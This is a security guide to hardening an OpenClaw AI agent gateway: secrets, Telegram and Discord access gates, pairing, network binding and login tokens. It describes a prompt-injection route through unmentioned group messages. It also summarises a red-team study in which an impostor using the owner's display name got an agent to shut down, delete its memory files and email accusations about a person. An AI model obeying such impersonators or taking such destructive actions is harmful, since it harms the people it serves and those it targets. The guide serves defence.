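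The gateway runs as the owner of `openclaw.json`, and so do the agent's commands when there is no sandbox. In the example installation, a stranger on Telegram could ask the agent to print the file, and its permissions would allow it even after `chmod 600`. To prevent this, the operator has to close the channel, restrict the agent's tools or move the secrets elsewhere.

The December catalogue lists no similar warning for a gateway token, a model provider's API key or a Discord bot token, all of which can also be in the configuration. A separate command with a similar name, `openclaw secrets audit --check`, searches more widely. As of May 2026, it reported:

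- secrets in plain text in `openclaw.json`, `auth-profiles.json`, `.env` and the model lists that OpenClaw generates;
- web request headers with names that suggest a credential;
- references to secrets that OpenClaw can't look up;
- stored credentials that take priority over the reference the operator configured;
- leftovers from older storage formats.

OpenClaw's alternative to plain text is a SecretRef, an entry that gives the location of a secret instead of its value. The following one makes OpenClaw take an OpenAI key from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts:

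```json5
{ source: "env", provider: "default", id: "OPENAI_API_KEY" }
```

A SecretRef can also refer to a file or a program, such as a password manager's command-line tool. To convert existing secrets, the operator runs `openclaw secrets configure --apply` and then repeats the secrets audit. The conversion is complete only when that second audit finds no secrets in plain text. OpenClaw deliberately keeps no backup of the old values, so the operator should make sure that each secret is stored somewhere safe before converting.

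How much it helps to move a key out of `openclaw.json` depends on where the key goes. If the operator puts it in another file that the agent can read, strangers who control the agent can still get it. An environment variable keeps the key out of files, but on Linux other programs running as the same user can usually read the gateway's environment. OpenClaw says that SecretRefs don't isolate one process from another, and it recommends a container, a separate operating-system account or an outside credential service for whatever the agent must not reach.

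### Secrets outside the checked paths

The permission checks cover a fixed list of paths, but people keep keys in many other places, including shell start-up files such as `~/.bashrc` or `~/.zshrc`, which run whenever the user opens a terminal. OpenClaw can optionally import variables from the login shell, so the gateway may well use a key stored there. None of the `fs.` checks in the catalogue covers these files.

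Secrets may also be stored in the `.env` file that many software projects use for settings. OpenClaw ignores provider keys and its own control settings when they appear in the `.env` file of an agent's workspace, the folder where the agent does its work. This prevents a downloaded project from redirecting the agent to an attacker's account. However, an agent with file access can still read any key the operator left in the file.

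Backups contain the same secrets under different permissions. OpenClaw suggests keeping the agent's workspace in a private Git repository and warns against committing anything from the state directory. The operator should check the workspace for `.env` files before the first commit, because deleting a key later doesn't remove it from the repository's history. Copied configuration files and old model lists need the same protection as the originals until the operator deletes them.

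Permissions also don't restrict the machine's administrators or anyone who removes an unencrypted disk and reads it on another computer. OpenClaw recommends full-disk encryption to protect a removed disk, but encryption doesn't help against malicious software on a running machine, where the disk is already unlocked.

### A documented theft of OpenClaw files

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company that tracks stolen data, reported that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The malware was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, files, and other valuable data from an infected computer. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018.

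The malware had no special feature for OpenClaw. It searched for certain file types and for folder names that often indicate secrets, and `.openclaw` matched. Hudson Rock listed these files among those taken:

| File | Contents | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Gateway token, email address and workspace path | Logging in to the gateway, if the attacker can reach its port |
| `device.json` | The device's public and private keys | Signing messages as the victim's device |
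| `soul.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md` | The agent's instructions and memory | Learning about the victim's life and work |

Hudson Rock documented the theft of the files but no later misuse of them. It inferred from the agent's instructions that the memory files probably held private messages and calendar entries. An outside attacker could do little with the gateway token if the gateway accepted only loopback connections. The private key is more troubling, because Hudson Rock thinks it could help an attacker get past checks on trusted devices.

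Infostealers usually run under the victim's own account, and if this one did, file modes of 600 would not have stopped the theft. An installation can pass every `fs.` check and still lose all these files to a malicious download. An operator who discovers such an infection should use a clean machine to replace the gateway token, the device keys and every other credential in the state directory.

File permissions can help protect the gateway's state directory from malware if the gateway has its own operating-system account. Malware that arrives through the operator's browser or email then runs under a different account, and setting the directory to mode 700 keeps it out unless it gains administrator rights. OpenClaw recommends a dedicated account on shared hosts, but this protection is a good reason to use one on a personal computer too.

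## Checking who can message the agent

In the example installation, the operator's first job is to stop strangers from messaging the agent on Telegram and Discord. Several settings together determine whether a message reaches the agent, and some control less than their names suggest.

### The gates a message passes through

OpenClaw applies up to six tests, or gates, to an incoming message. The mention requirement doesn't apply to private messages, and command authorization matters only if the message contains a command.

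| Gate | What it controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Channel account | Which of the operator's bots or phone numbers receives the message, and therefore which settings apply | Who may write to that account |
| DM or group policy | Whether strangers, listed senders or nobody can get through | Which people are on the list |
| Allowlists | Which senders and rooms get through | What an approved sender may ask for |
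| Mention requirement | Whether a group message starts a response | Whether the model later reads the message as background |
| Command authorization | Who may use slash commands, such as `/update` | Requests in ordinary language |
| Choice of session | Which running conversation the message joins | Who is allowed to read that conversation |

On Discord, a first-gate policy set for one account overrides the channel-wide policy, according to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*. When a channel has several accounts, an operator who tightens only the channel-wide policy can therefore leave open a bot whose account has its own, looser policy.

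OpenClaw's *Groups* gives the order of checks for group messages as group policy, then group allowlists, then the mention requirement. By default, the agent responds in a group only when someone mentions it. On Discord and Telegram, replying to one of the bot's messages counts as a mention, but the allowlist still blocks senders who aren't on it.

Messages can reach the model even if they don't meet the mention requirement. OpenClaw stores messages that don't mention the bot and can include them as background when somebody mentions it later. By default, OpenClaw also passes on quoted text and thread history from people who aren't on the allowlist. A group member who can't trigger the agent can therefore post a prompt injection and wait for the operator to mention the bot.

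Setting `contextVisibility` to `allowlist` limits this background to approved senders. `allowlist_quote` does the same but also keeps any message an approved sender explicitly quotes. The December catalogue lists no check for this setting, so the operator has to look it up in each channel's configuration.

Command authorization can have its own list, `commands.allowFrom`. Without that list, it uses the channel's allowlist and pairing approvals. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* warns that commands are effectively open to everyone on a channel if its allowlist is empty or contains the wildcard `"*"`.

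OpenClaw reserves its most powerful commands for an owner, whose ID is in `commands.ownerAllowFrom`. An owner can update OpenClaw, restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve shell commands. GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.21 that let a stranger pass the owner check on some channels if the allowlist contained a wildcard and the operator had named no owner. Naming an owner removes one of those conditions.

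### DM policies and group policies

There are four DM policies:

| DM policy | What happens when an unknown person sends a private message |
|---|---|
| `pairing` | The person gets a code, and the gateway ignores their messages until the operator approves them |
| `allowlist` | The gateway blocks the message and sends no code |
| `open` | The gateway accepts the message if the channel's allowlist contains `"*"` |
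| `disabled` | The gateway ignores the message, as it does every private message |

The three group policies are similar, but none of them offers pairing:

| Group policy | What happens to a group message |
|---|---|
| `allowlist` | The gateway accepts it only from permitted groups and senders |
| `open` | The gateway skips the group allowlists, but the mention requirement still applies |
| `disabled` | The gateway drops it |

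The usual defaults are `pairing` for private messages and `allowlist` for groups, where messages must also mention the agent. If the group allowlist is empty, the gateway blocks all group messages. OpenClaw exempts some workspace channels from these defaults. On one of them, ClickClack, a new employee may be able to use the agent as soon as they join the workspace. The operator should therefore look up the defaults for each channel in use.

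According to OpenClaw, an open group policy is normal for a private room whose members the operator trusts, such as a family chat. It recommends sender allowlists or a mention requirement where strangers can join or post. The plain audit reads the configuration but not the membership list, so it can't tell a family chat from a public one.

For Telegram, `groups` lists the permitted groups, and `groupAllowFrom` lists the people who may trigger the agent inside them. OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* describes putting a group's ID in `groupAllowFrom` as a common mistake. If `groupAllowFrom` is missing, OpenClaw uses the private-message allowlist, `allowFrom`, instead.

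### Pairing step by step

OpenClaw's *Pairing* documents the procedure as of November 2026. On Telegram, it works like this:

1. An unknown person sends the bot a private message. The gateway creates a request and replies with an eight-character code, but does not process the message.
2. The person gives the code to the operator.
3. The operator runs `openclaw pairing list telegram` to see the pending requests.
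4. If the code and sender are the expected ones, the operator runs `openclaw pairing approve telegram <CODE>`. The web interface offers the same choice under Settings → Channels.
5. The gateway records the approval and accepts private messages from that sender.

A code expires after an hour, and the gateway sends a new one only when it creates a new request. Each channel account can have up to three pending requests, so three strangers can fill the queue, and the gateway will ignore a friend's request until there is room.

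The code helps the operator match a request to a person. It is not a password, because the gateway sends it to anyone who asks for access. Its alphabet leaves out 0, O, 1 and I, which mainly prevents misreading. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* says this prevents social engineering, but an impostor can still send a legible code and claim to be the operator's colleague. The operator should confirm the code with the colleague by phone or in person.

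The first approval needs extra care because, if the gateway has no owner yet, approving someone from the command line also makes that person the owner. An operator who tests pairing with a friend's account could give the friend the right to change the gateway's configuration. Later approvals grant only access to private messages. In the web interface, making someone the owner is a separate option.

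Pairing also doesn't admit anyone to a group. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) reports a bug in version 2026.2.25 that let a sender with only a pairing approval pass the group's sender check on the BlueBubbles channel.

OpenClaw has changed where it stores approvals. Older gateways used files in the `credentials` folder, such as the `telegram-allowFrom.json` file described earlier. By November, channels using the standard pairing system kept pending requests and approvals in `~/.openclaw/state/openclaw.sqlite` and no longer read the old files. `openclaw doctor --fix` imports those files into the database. After the import, removing a former colleague from an old file does not revoke that person's access.

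Anyone who can write to the database can approve a sender, so the state directory's permissions protect the approvals too.

### The example's Telegram and Discord settings

The relevant part of the example's configuration might look like this:

```json5
{
  channels: {
    telegram: { dmPolicy: "open", allowFrom: ["*"] },
    discord: { groupPolicy: "open" },
  },
}
```

Suppose a stranger finds the Telegram bot by searching for its username and asks it to list the files on the server. The DM policy is open and the wildcard matches every sender, so the message gets through. It doesn't have to mention the bot because it is a private message. It joins the main session, where the operator's own private messages also go by default. The model then receives the request and has access to the agent's usual tools.

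On Discord, the stranger has to share a server with the bot and mention it. The operator may have added the bot to one small server, but the open policy would also apply to any larger server it joins later.

These settings should produce the following findings about who can reach the agent:

| Cause | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can send a private message on Telegram | `channels.telegram.dm.open` | critical |
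| All those senders share the main session | `channels.telegram.dm.scope_main_multiuser` | warn |
| The open policies suggest that several people use the gateway | `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | warn |

The earlier list of findings for this installation left out the second one because it didn't specify a session setting. With the default setting, the warning should appear.

The catalogue has no general `channels.` check for an open Discord group policy. In this installation, the problem appears under `security.exposure.`, the family of checks for open access combined with powerful tools. An operator who filters the report for `channels.` could fix Telegram and leave Discord open.

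For a gateway with one user, the repaired settings could be:

```json5
{
  channels: {
    telegram: {
      dmPolicy: "allowlist",
      allowFrom: ["<your numeric Telegram user ID>"],
    },
    discord: {
      groupPolicy: "allowlist",
      guilds: {
        "<server ID>": {
          requireMention: true,
          users: ["<your numeric Discord user ID>"],
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
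```

A guild is Discord's name for a server. Listing a server without the `users` line lets every member message the agent. The audit reports that omission as a warning, `channels.discord.allowlisted_groups.broad_members`. An operator who changes the policy from `open` to `allowlist` and adds only the server's ID will see this new finding in place of some old ones. Accepting the warning is reasonable on a server with three trusted friends, but not on one with a public invitation link.

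The operator can also restrict access by role, but a sender then needs to match only one of the two lists. If `users` contains only the operator and `roles` contains a role that 200 members have, all 200 can trigger the agent. A room's own `users: ["*"]` also overrides the server's list, which removes the restriction in that room.

On Telegram, the operator must replace the wildcard with an ID rather than just delete it. OpenClaw rejects a configuration with the `allowlist` policy and an empty `allowFrom`. The running gateway would skip the invalid edit and keep its previous settings, so the bot would remain open to everyone. An operator who doesn't know their Telegram ID can set the policy to `pairing`, message the bot and read the ID in its reply.

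### Findings that need a closer look

The warning `channels.<provider>.dm.open_invalid` (where `<provider>` is a channel such as `telegram`) means that the DM policy is open but the allowlist does not contain `"*"`. With these settings, the gateway admits only the senders on the list, despite the policy's name.

Adding the wildcard would resolve the contradiction, but it would let anyone message the agent. If the operator wants only the listed people to have access, the right fix is to change the policy to `allowlist`.

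The audit reports `channels.<provider>.account.read_only_resolution` when it can't fully examine a channel account, for example because the account's token is unavailable. The severity is only `warn`, but the account could have an open DM policy that the report doesn't mention. The operator should fix whatever prevented the full check and run the audit again before opening the channel.

Channel plugins can also supply their own warning text. These warnings appear under IDs such as `channels.telegram.warning.1`, and OpenClaw assigns their severity based on the text. The ID doesn't describe the problem, so the operator has to read the finding's detail.

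### Why allowlists should use stable IDs

The audit checks whether allowlists depend on names, email addresses or other labels that can change, rather than on numeric user IDs, which stay the same. Many chat services let people change their display names, and some let a new user take a username that somebody else has given up.

On channels that can match senders by changeable names, OpenClaw turns this matching off by default. An allowlist entry that consists only of such a name then admits nobody, and the audit reports the warning `allowFrom.mutable_entries_inert`. Switching on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` is one way to make the entry work, but it may also admit anyone else who takes the name.

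The severities can mislead here because names that don't work produce a warning, while active name matching produces only an `info` finding, `allowFrom.dangerous_name_matching_enabled`. However, OpenClaw also reports every setting whose name begins with "dangerous" under `config.insecure_or_dangerous_flags`, which is a warning. The safe fix is to replace the names with IDs and leave name matching off.

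The audit can't detect a bug that makes the gateway match names. According to GitLab, a past flaw let Telegram allowlists match usernames instead of numeric IDs. GitLab's *GHSA-f5mf-3r52-r83w* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the channel for personal accounts on Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app. The channel's allowlist accepted group names, so under some settings another group with the same name as an allowed one could reach the agent.

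An experiment with OpenClaw agents shows how much damage someone can do by copying a name. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had email accounts, Discord access and unrestricted use of a shell. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris.

A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

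The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as the owner. It complied with a request to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access. In a later test, another impostor using the name "Chris" got Ash to email accusations against a named person to its whole contact list.

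These are individual cases, and Shapira and colleagues report that several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The researchers had deliberately let people other than the owner talk to the agents and left the model to identify them, so the model made the mistake. The study doesn't describe a gateway allowlist that accepted a false name.

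The case is still good evidence for having the gateway check IDs. If the allowlists for private messages and server channels had contained only the real Chris's numeric ID, the impostor's request would not have reached the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions, which they call a partial remedy for Discord. That would help the model recognize an impostor, but it would still have to compare the IDs correctly every time.

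When several people need access, an allowlist can't stop one approved person from pretending to be another. The owner check for commands doesn't help much either, because Ash's impersonator made requests in ordinary language. OpenClaw can restrict tools by sender with `toolsBySender`. Its entries should use the `id:` prefix rather than `name:` or `username:`.

### Two approved senders in one conversation

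Allowlists and pairing control who can message the agent, but they don't separate those people's conversations. By default, OpenClaw puts all private messages to an agent into one session, so that an operator can start a conversation on Telegram and continue it on WhatsApp.

Suppose the operator has approved two housemates, Ana and Ben, on Telegram. Ana asks the agent to draft a letter to her clinic about a test result. An hour later, Ben writes, "Where were we?" His message joins the same session, so the model receives Ana's request as part of the conversation and may answer Ben by describing her letter.

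No gate has failed, because both people have permission to use the agent. The audit should report `channels.telegram.dm.scope_main_multiuser`, a warning. The operator can separate the conversations with this setting:

```json5
{
  session: { dmScope: "per-channel-peer" },
}
```

Ben's next message then goes to a session of his own, and the model no longer receives Ana's messages as part of the conversation. OpenClaw's *Session management* lists four values for the setting:

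| `session.dmScope` | Which private messages share a session |
|---|---|
| `main` (default) | All of them |
| `per-peer` | Those from the same sender, across channels |
| `per-channel-peer` | Those from the same sender on the same channel |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | Those from the same sender to the same account on the same channel |

The second-to-last value suits most shared gateways, and the last is for channels with several accounts. If Ana uses both Telegram and WhatsApp, you can set `session.identityLinks` so that OpenClaw treats both accounts as hers.

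Approving even one other person can expose the operator's private messages, because they are in the same main session. A housemate who only wants to add something to the shopping list could learn what the operator discussed with the agent that morning.

United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes the default as putting all conversations into a single shared context. According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, only private messages share a context by default, and each group gets its own session. An operator can still merge a group into the main session by setting `session.groupScope` to `main`. The audit then reports `security.trust_model.group_scope_main`, because everyone in the group shares the main session's context.

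Separate sessions are not a strong barrier. OpenClaw describes the key that identifies a session as a way to route messages, not as a permission. If the agent runs outside a sandbox with its default session tools, Ben could ask it to search Ana's session. The two sessions can also share the agent's workspace and memory. Changing `dmScope` only prevents accidental mixing between people who trust each other.

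### The test for a gateway with several users

`security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` warns that a gateway meant for one operator seems to have several users. The audit infers this from settings such as an open DM or group policy, a configured group, or a wildcard in a sender list.

The warning may persist after the operator repairs the example installation, because the Discord server is still a configured group. Only the operator's ID can trigger the agent there, so the warning would be a false alarm, and the operator can record why they accepted it.

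The test can also miss a shared gateway. For example, a Telegram allowlist might contain the numeric IDs of five colleagues, with no groups configured. OpenClaw's examples of multi-user signals don't include a list like this. The audit should warn about the shared session at first, but that warning goes away once the operator sets `dmScope` to `per-channel-peer`. The report may then contain no sign that five people can use the same tools and accounts.

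The operator should count the people who can trigger the agent, including everyone with a pairing approval. If several people who trust each other can trigger it, OpenClaw recommends running every session in a sandbox, limiting file access to the workspace, and keeping personal accounts and credentials off the gateway.

### How access can change after the audit

An allowlist that was correct during the audit can change later. GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) describes a flaw in the `/allowlist` command, which edits the lists of permitted senders. Before version 2026.3.24, a program or user logged in to the gateway with write permission could use the command to make changes that should have required administrator permission. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* rates the flaw high severity, with a score of 7.1.

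An attacker needed a login to exploit this flaw, so a stranger on Telegram could not have used it to add themselves. But someone with limited access could have added another person's ID after a clean audit. The next audit would not flag the new ID itself. At most, having a second sender might trigger the warning about a shared session.

Updating OpenClaw fixes the flaw, but the operator has to remove any unwanted entries by hand. If the installation ran an affected version, the operator should compare `allowFrom` and `groupAllowFrom` on every channel with the inventory from the first audit.

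Routine use changes access as well. Every pairing approval adds a sender, and changes to a Discord policy in the web interface take effect without a restart. On Telegram, an owner can send `/activation always` to make the agent respond to group messages that don't mention it. This overrides the group's `requireMention` setting but doesn't change the configuration file, so the file may not match the agent's behavior. Sending a group message from an approved account without mentioning the agent shows which rule is in force.

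## Checking network exposure and gateway login

Closing Telegram and Discord to strangers does not protect the gateway's own port. Anyone who can connect to that port and log in has the operator's powers. In the example installation, the gateway accepts connections from the local network, and its login token has only 12 characters.

### Bind addresses and the port

According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway uses a single port, 18789 by default, for the web interface, the HTTP endpoints that other programs can call, and the WebSocket connections (two-way connections that stay open) used by the operator's own clients. Opening the port for one of these therefore exposes all three.

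A computer usually has several network addresses, such as loopback, an address on the home or office network, and perhaps one on a private network. The `gateway.bind` setting determines which of them accept connections:

| `gateway.bind` | Address | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|
| `loopback` | 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same machine |
| `lan` | 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's addresses | Any machine that can reach one of them |
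| `tailnet` | The machine's Tailscale address, or loopback if it has none | Devices on the operator's Tailscale network |
| `custom` | One address that the operator chooses | Machines that can reach that address |
| `auto` | 0.0.0.0 in a container | The same as `lan` |

The name of the `lan` setting can be misleading. On a laptop behind a home router, the setting usually opens the gateway only to the home network. On a rented server with a public address, it opens the gateway to the internet unless a firewall blocks the port.

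The audit reads the bind mode from the configuration, but the gateway may use another value. According to OpenClaw's February documentation, a bind mode set on the command line overrides `gateway.bind`. OpenClaw's April audit code treats a missing value as `loopback`, whereas recent gateways in containers treat it as 0.0.0.0. An audit that follows the April rule would therefore skip several checks on a container that listens on all interfaces. Setting `gateway.bind` explicitly, and not overriding it at startup, avoids both mismatches.

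### Ways to reach the gateway

OpenClaw's exposure runbook recommends the narrowest route that does the job. The table lists the routes roughly from narrowest to widest, except for containers.

| Route | Required controls | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| SSH tunnel | Loopback bind, gateway login, a secure SSH account | None for the tunnel itself |
| Tailscale Serve | Loopback bind, a trusted host, known devices | `gateway.tailscale_serve` (info) |
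| Local network or tailnet bind | Gateway login, a firewall that admits known addresses, no port forwarding from the internet | `gateway.bind_no_auth` (critical), `gateway.auth_no_rate_limit` (warn), `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required` (critical) |
| Reverse proxy with its own login | Encryption, strict user list, no other path to the port | `gateway.trusted_proxy_auth` (critical) |
| Tailscale Funnel | Everything an internet-facing service needs, including a strong secret and limits on guesses | `gateway.tailscale_funnel` (critical) |
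| Published container port | Gateway login and firewall rules that apply to Docker | The same as for a local network bind |

An SSH tunnel suits one person who already has an account on the server. The command below makes port 18789 on the operator's laptop lead to the gateway's loopback address:

```bash
ssh -N -L 18789:127.0.0.1:18789 user@gateway-host
```

Tailscale is a service that joins a person's devices into a private network, called a tailnet. With Tailscale Serve, the gateway stays on loopback and Tailscale forwards connections to it from the tailnet. By default, the web interface then accepts the user's Tailscale identity in place of the token. The gateway looks up the owner of the connecting address through the local Tailscale program and compares it with the name in the request. OpenClaw warns that this check assumes a trusted host. If untrusted programs may run there, the operator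 should set `gateway.auth.allowTailscale` to false and require the token or password.

Funnel uses the same software to publish the gateway to the whole internet. The April code reports this as critical, but its checks for rate limits and browser origins depend only on the bind setting, which stays on loopback. The audit of a Funnel gateway can therefore show one critical finding and no warning about missing rate limits, even though the gateway needs rate limits more than one on a home network does.

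When a Docker container publishes a port, the traffic passes through Docker's forwarding rules and can bypass the host's ordinary rules for incoming connections. If an operator blocks port 18789 with UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, strangers may still be able to connect. OpenClaw puts the restrictions in a chain of rules called `DOCKER-USER`, which Docker evaluates first. IPv6 needs a matching set of rules. If only the host needs access, publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:18789:18789` is simpler.

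The gateway can also announce itself to nearby devices through mDNS, a protocol for finding services on a local network. In full mode, the announcement includes the machine's SSH port and the path to OpenClaw's command-line program, which can reveal a username. The audit reports `discovery.mdns_full_mode` as a warning, or as critical if the gateway binds beyond loopback. Minimal mode omits the port and the path.

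### Does OpenClaw listen on all addresses by default?

In February 2026, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* stated that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces "out of the box" and attributed more than 40,000 exposed instances to this default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which uses data from 31 January, describes OpenClaw as listening locally by default. Because both companies scan the internet professionally, the disagreement has spread into later articles.

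*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked the source code of version 2026.2.6-3 and found that the ordinary command-line program binds to loopback by default, while the Docker Compose file used `lan`. OpenClaw's documentation from the same month also gives loopback as the default.

Docker needs a wider bind because 127.0.0.1 inside a container refers to the container itself, so a gateway on loopback there doesn't receive traffic from a published port. OpenClaw's Docker setup script therefore selects `lan`, which lets a browser on the host connect. According to more recent OpenClaw documentation, the gateway uses 0.0.0.0 in any container it detects if `gateway.bind` is missing. Tailscale Serve and Funnel still force loopback.

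SecurityScorecard's statement is therefore wrong for an ordinary installation but effectively right for the Docker setup. It may also be more accurate for some older releases, since 78% of the web interfaces SecurityScorecard identified by title still had the name Clawdbot or Moltbot. But Censys examined instances with those same two names and described the default as local. The exposed instances are better evidence of container setups and deliberate changes than of a universal default.

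SecurityScorecard's suggested fix, `gateway.bind: "127.0.0.1"`, also needs correcting for current versions of OpenClaw. The setting takes the mode name `loopback`, and OpenClaw tells operators not to enter an address.

### Missing and placeholder secrets

The critical finding `gateway.bind_no_auth` means that a gateway is exposed without a secret. A current version should rarely produce it, because OpenClaw requires a login by default and refuses WebSocket connections if no valid login method exists. The February code also would not start a gateway that listened beyond loopback without a secret.

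An operator who sees the finding on a running gateway should check where the secret comes from. The April code looks for it in the configuration and in the environment of the audit process. If the gateway service receives its token from a separate environment, the audit may report the secret as missing even though the gateway has it.

The audit can also pass a gateway that has no login, because the April code accepts `gateway.remote.token` as evidence of one. OpenClaw describes that setting as a client credential, which doesn't protect the gateway by itself. The token should be in `gateway.auth.token` or in the source that setting refers to.

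`gateway.loopback_no_auth`, which flags a loopback gateway without authentication, is also critical. A reverse proxy on the same machine could forward outside requests to the unprotected port, and any other local account could connect directly.

The `gateway.token_placeholder_value` and `gateway.password_placeholder_value` checks flag a secret that is blank or set to the literal word "undefined" or "null". A setup script can write these words by accident when a variable has no value. The gateway refuses such secrets at startup, along with placeholders from published examples.

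### Why 24 characters are not enough

The April code applied the 24-character minimum only to tokens, but the December catalogue has the same warning for passwords, `gateway.password_too_short`.

The test counts characters, but how hard a secret is to guess depends on how many possible values an attacker would have to try. If a computer chooses each character independently and evenly from *k* symbols, a secret of *n* characters has *kⁿ* possible values. A person who follows a pattern chooses from far fewer values.

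In *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, Luz (2026) measured more than 300 password guesses per second from a web page against a gateway on the same machine. The table uses 300 guesses per second and, for the first two rows, assumes that the attacker has thought of the password's pattern.

| Secret | Characters | Possible values | Time to try them all | Length warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
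| An entry from a list of 100,000 known long passwords | 24 or more | 10⁵ | 6 minutes | No |
| A six-digit number typed four times | 24 | 10⁶ | 56 minutes | No |
| 12 random letters and digits | 12 | 62¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ | 340 billion years | Yes |
| 24 random hexadecimal digits | 24 | 16²⁴ ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁸ years | No |

The audit passes the two weak secrets and warns about the one with 12 random characters, which would take about 340,000 years to guess even at a million times this speed. The warning is still a useful reminder to check the secret, because short secrets are often ones that people made up.

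If a password manager generated the example's 12-character token, the short length is a minor problem, but if the token is `lobster12345`, the problem is urgent. In either case, the operator can replace it with the output of `openssl rand -hex 32`, the command OpenClaw recommends. This produces 64 hexadecimal digits, with 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

### Limits on repeated guesses

The `gateway.auth_no_rate_limit` finding appears if the gateway listens beyond loopback and the configuration sets no limit on failed logins. The fix suggested in the April code is to block an address for five minutes after ten failures within a minute. In February, Luz described these limits as the gateway's standard protection, so the finding may mean only that nobody has set them explicitly.

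With these limits, an attacker who makes nine guesses a minute from one address never triggers the block and can try about 12,960 passwords a day. Trying all 100,000 passwords on the list would take about eight days instead of six minutes. With a hundred addresses, the attacker could finish in about two hours, so rate limits slow attacks on a weak password but don't make it safe.

### Letting a proxy identify the user

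A reverse proxy is a server that receives requests from users and passes them to another program. Some companies use one to log employees in before they reach internal services. When `gateway.auth.mode` is set to `trusted-proxy`, the gateway relies on the proxy to log users in and reads the user's name from a header, a labelled line in each request.

The gateway then depends on nobody else being able to write that header. Suppose the proxy has the address 10.0.0.1, but the operator enters the whole range 10.0.0.0/8 in `gateway.trustedProxies`. Any machine in the range that can reach the port could send a request with the operator's name in the header. The December catalogue lists no check for an overly wide range. The related checks cover other mistakes:

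| Finding | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_auth` | critical | The proxy now decides who gets in |
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_no_proxies` | critical | The list of proxies is empty, so the gateway rejects every request |
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_no_user_header` | critical | The gateway doesn't know which header contains the user's name |
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_no_allowlist` | warn | Every user whom the proxy logs in can use the gateway |
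| `gateway.trusted_proxy_allow_loopback` | warn | The gateway accepts proxies on its own machine, where other local programs could forge the header |

The first finding appears even if the setup is correct. Before accepting it, the operator has to confirm that the proxy encrypts traffic and logs users in, that the proxy list contains only the proxy's own addresses, and that a firewall blocks every other path to the port. The finding will remain, so the operator should record why they accepted it.

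Proxies also pass on the user's address in the `X-Forwarded-For` header. The proxy must overwrite any value the user supplied, or a stranger could claim to be connecting from a trusted address. A fallback header, `X-Real-IP`, carries the same risk. If the operator has switched on this fallback, the audit reports `gateway.real_ip_fallback_enabled` as a warning or a critical finding, depending on the exposure.

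### Browser origins

The gateway uses login secrets to control who can use it, and it can also limit which web pages can connect. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the page's origin, such as `https://control.example.com`. The gateway can check this origin against `gateway.controlUi.allowedOrigins` and refuse the connection if the origin isn't listed.

The example has no list of allowed origins, which produces the critical finding `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required`. In current versions, the operator can write the list or set `gateway.publicOrigin`, from which OpenClaw derives it.

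Two shortcuts clear the finding without protecting the gateway. The wildcard `"*"` accepts every page and produces `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_wildcard` instead. `dangerouslyAllowHostHeaderOriginFallback` makes the gateway compare the page's origin with the hostname in the request, but an attacker can control both by pointing their own domain at the gateway's address (DNS rebinding). Each shortcut produces its own finding, which is critical beyond loopback and a warning otherwise. The April remedy text mentions the second setting as an option for people who rely on it intentionally, but an operator who only wants to clear the report should list the real origins.

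### HTTP endpoints and connected devices

Other programs can use the gateway through HTTP endpoints such as `/v1/chat/completions`, which sends a request to an agent, and `/tools/invoke`, which runs a tool directly. If `gateway.auth.mode` is `none`, the audit reports `gateway.http.no_auth` as a warning or a critical finding.

A token protects these endpoints, but OpenClaw treats anyone with this shared secret as a full operator, even if the request specifies narrower permissions. A home automation script that only needs to send a daily question would therefore have a credential that can change the gateway's configuration. OpenClaw recommends a separate gateway for programs the operator doesn't fully trust.

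Some tools are off by default for `/tools/invoke`, including ones that start new sessions or administer the gateway. Re-enabling them triggers the finding `gateway.tools_invoke_http.dangerous_allow`. In the April code, this finding is a warning on loopback and critical with a wider bind or Funnel. The `info` finding `gateway.http.session_key_override_enabled` means that callers can choose which session receives their request.

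Two checks cover nodes, which are the connected phones and computers. `gateway.nodes.allow_commands_dangerous` appears when the gateway allows commands that use the camera, screen, contacts, calendar or text messages. `gateway.nodes.deny_commands_ineffective`, which is easier to overlook, appears when the operator tried to block commands with a pattern but the gateway doesn't treat the entry as one, so the block may not cover what the operator intended.

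### Webhook tokens

A webhook lets an outside service trigger the agent by sending a request to the gateway. Suppose a software team gives its build service a webhook token to report failed builds. If that token is also the gateway token, someone who steals it from the build service can log in as the operator. The audit reports this as critical under `hooks.token_reuse_gateway_token`, and the operator should generate a new token for either the webhook or the gateway.

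The other checks limit what the holder of a valid webhook token can do:

| Finding | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `hooks.token_too_short` | warn | Attackers may be able to guess the token |
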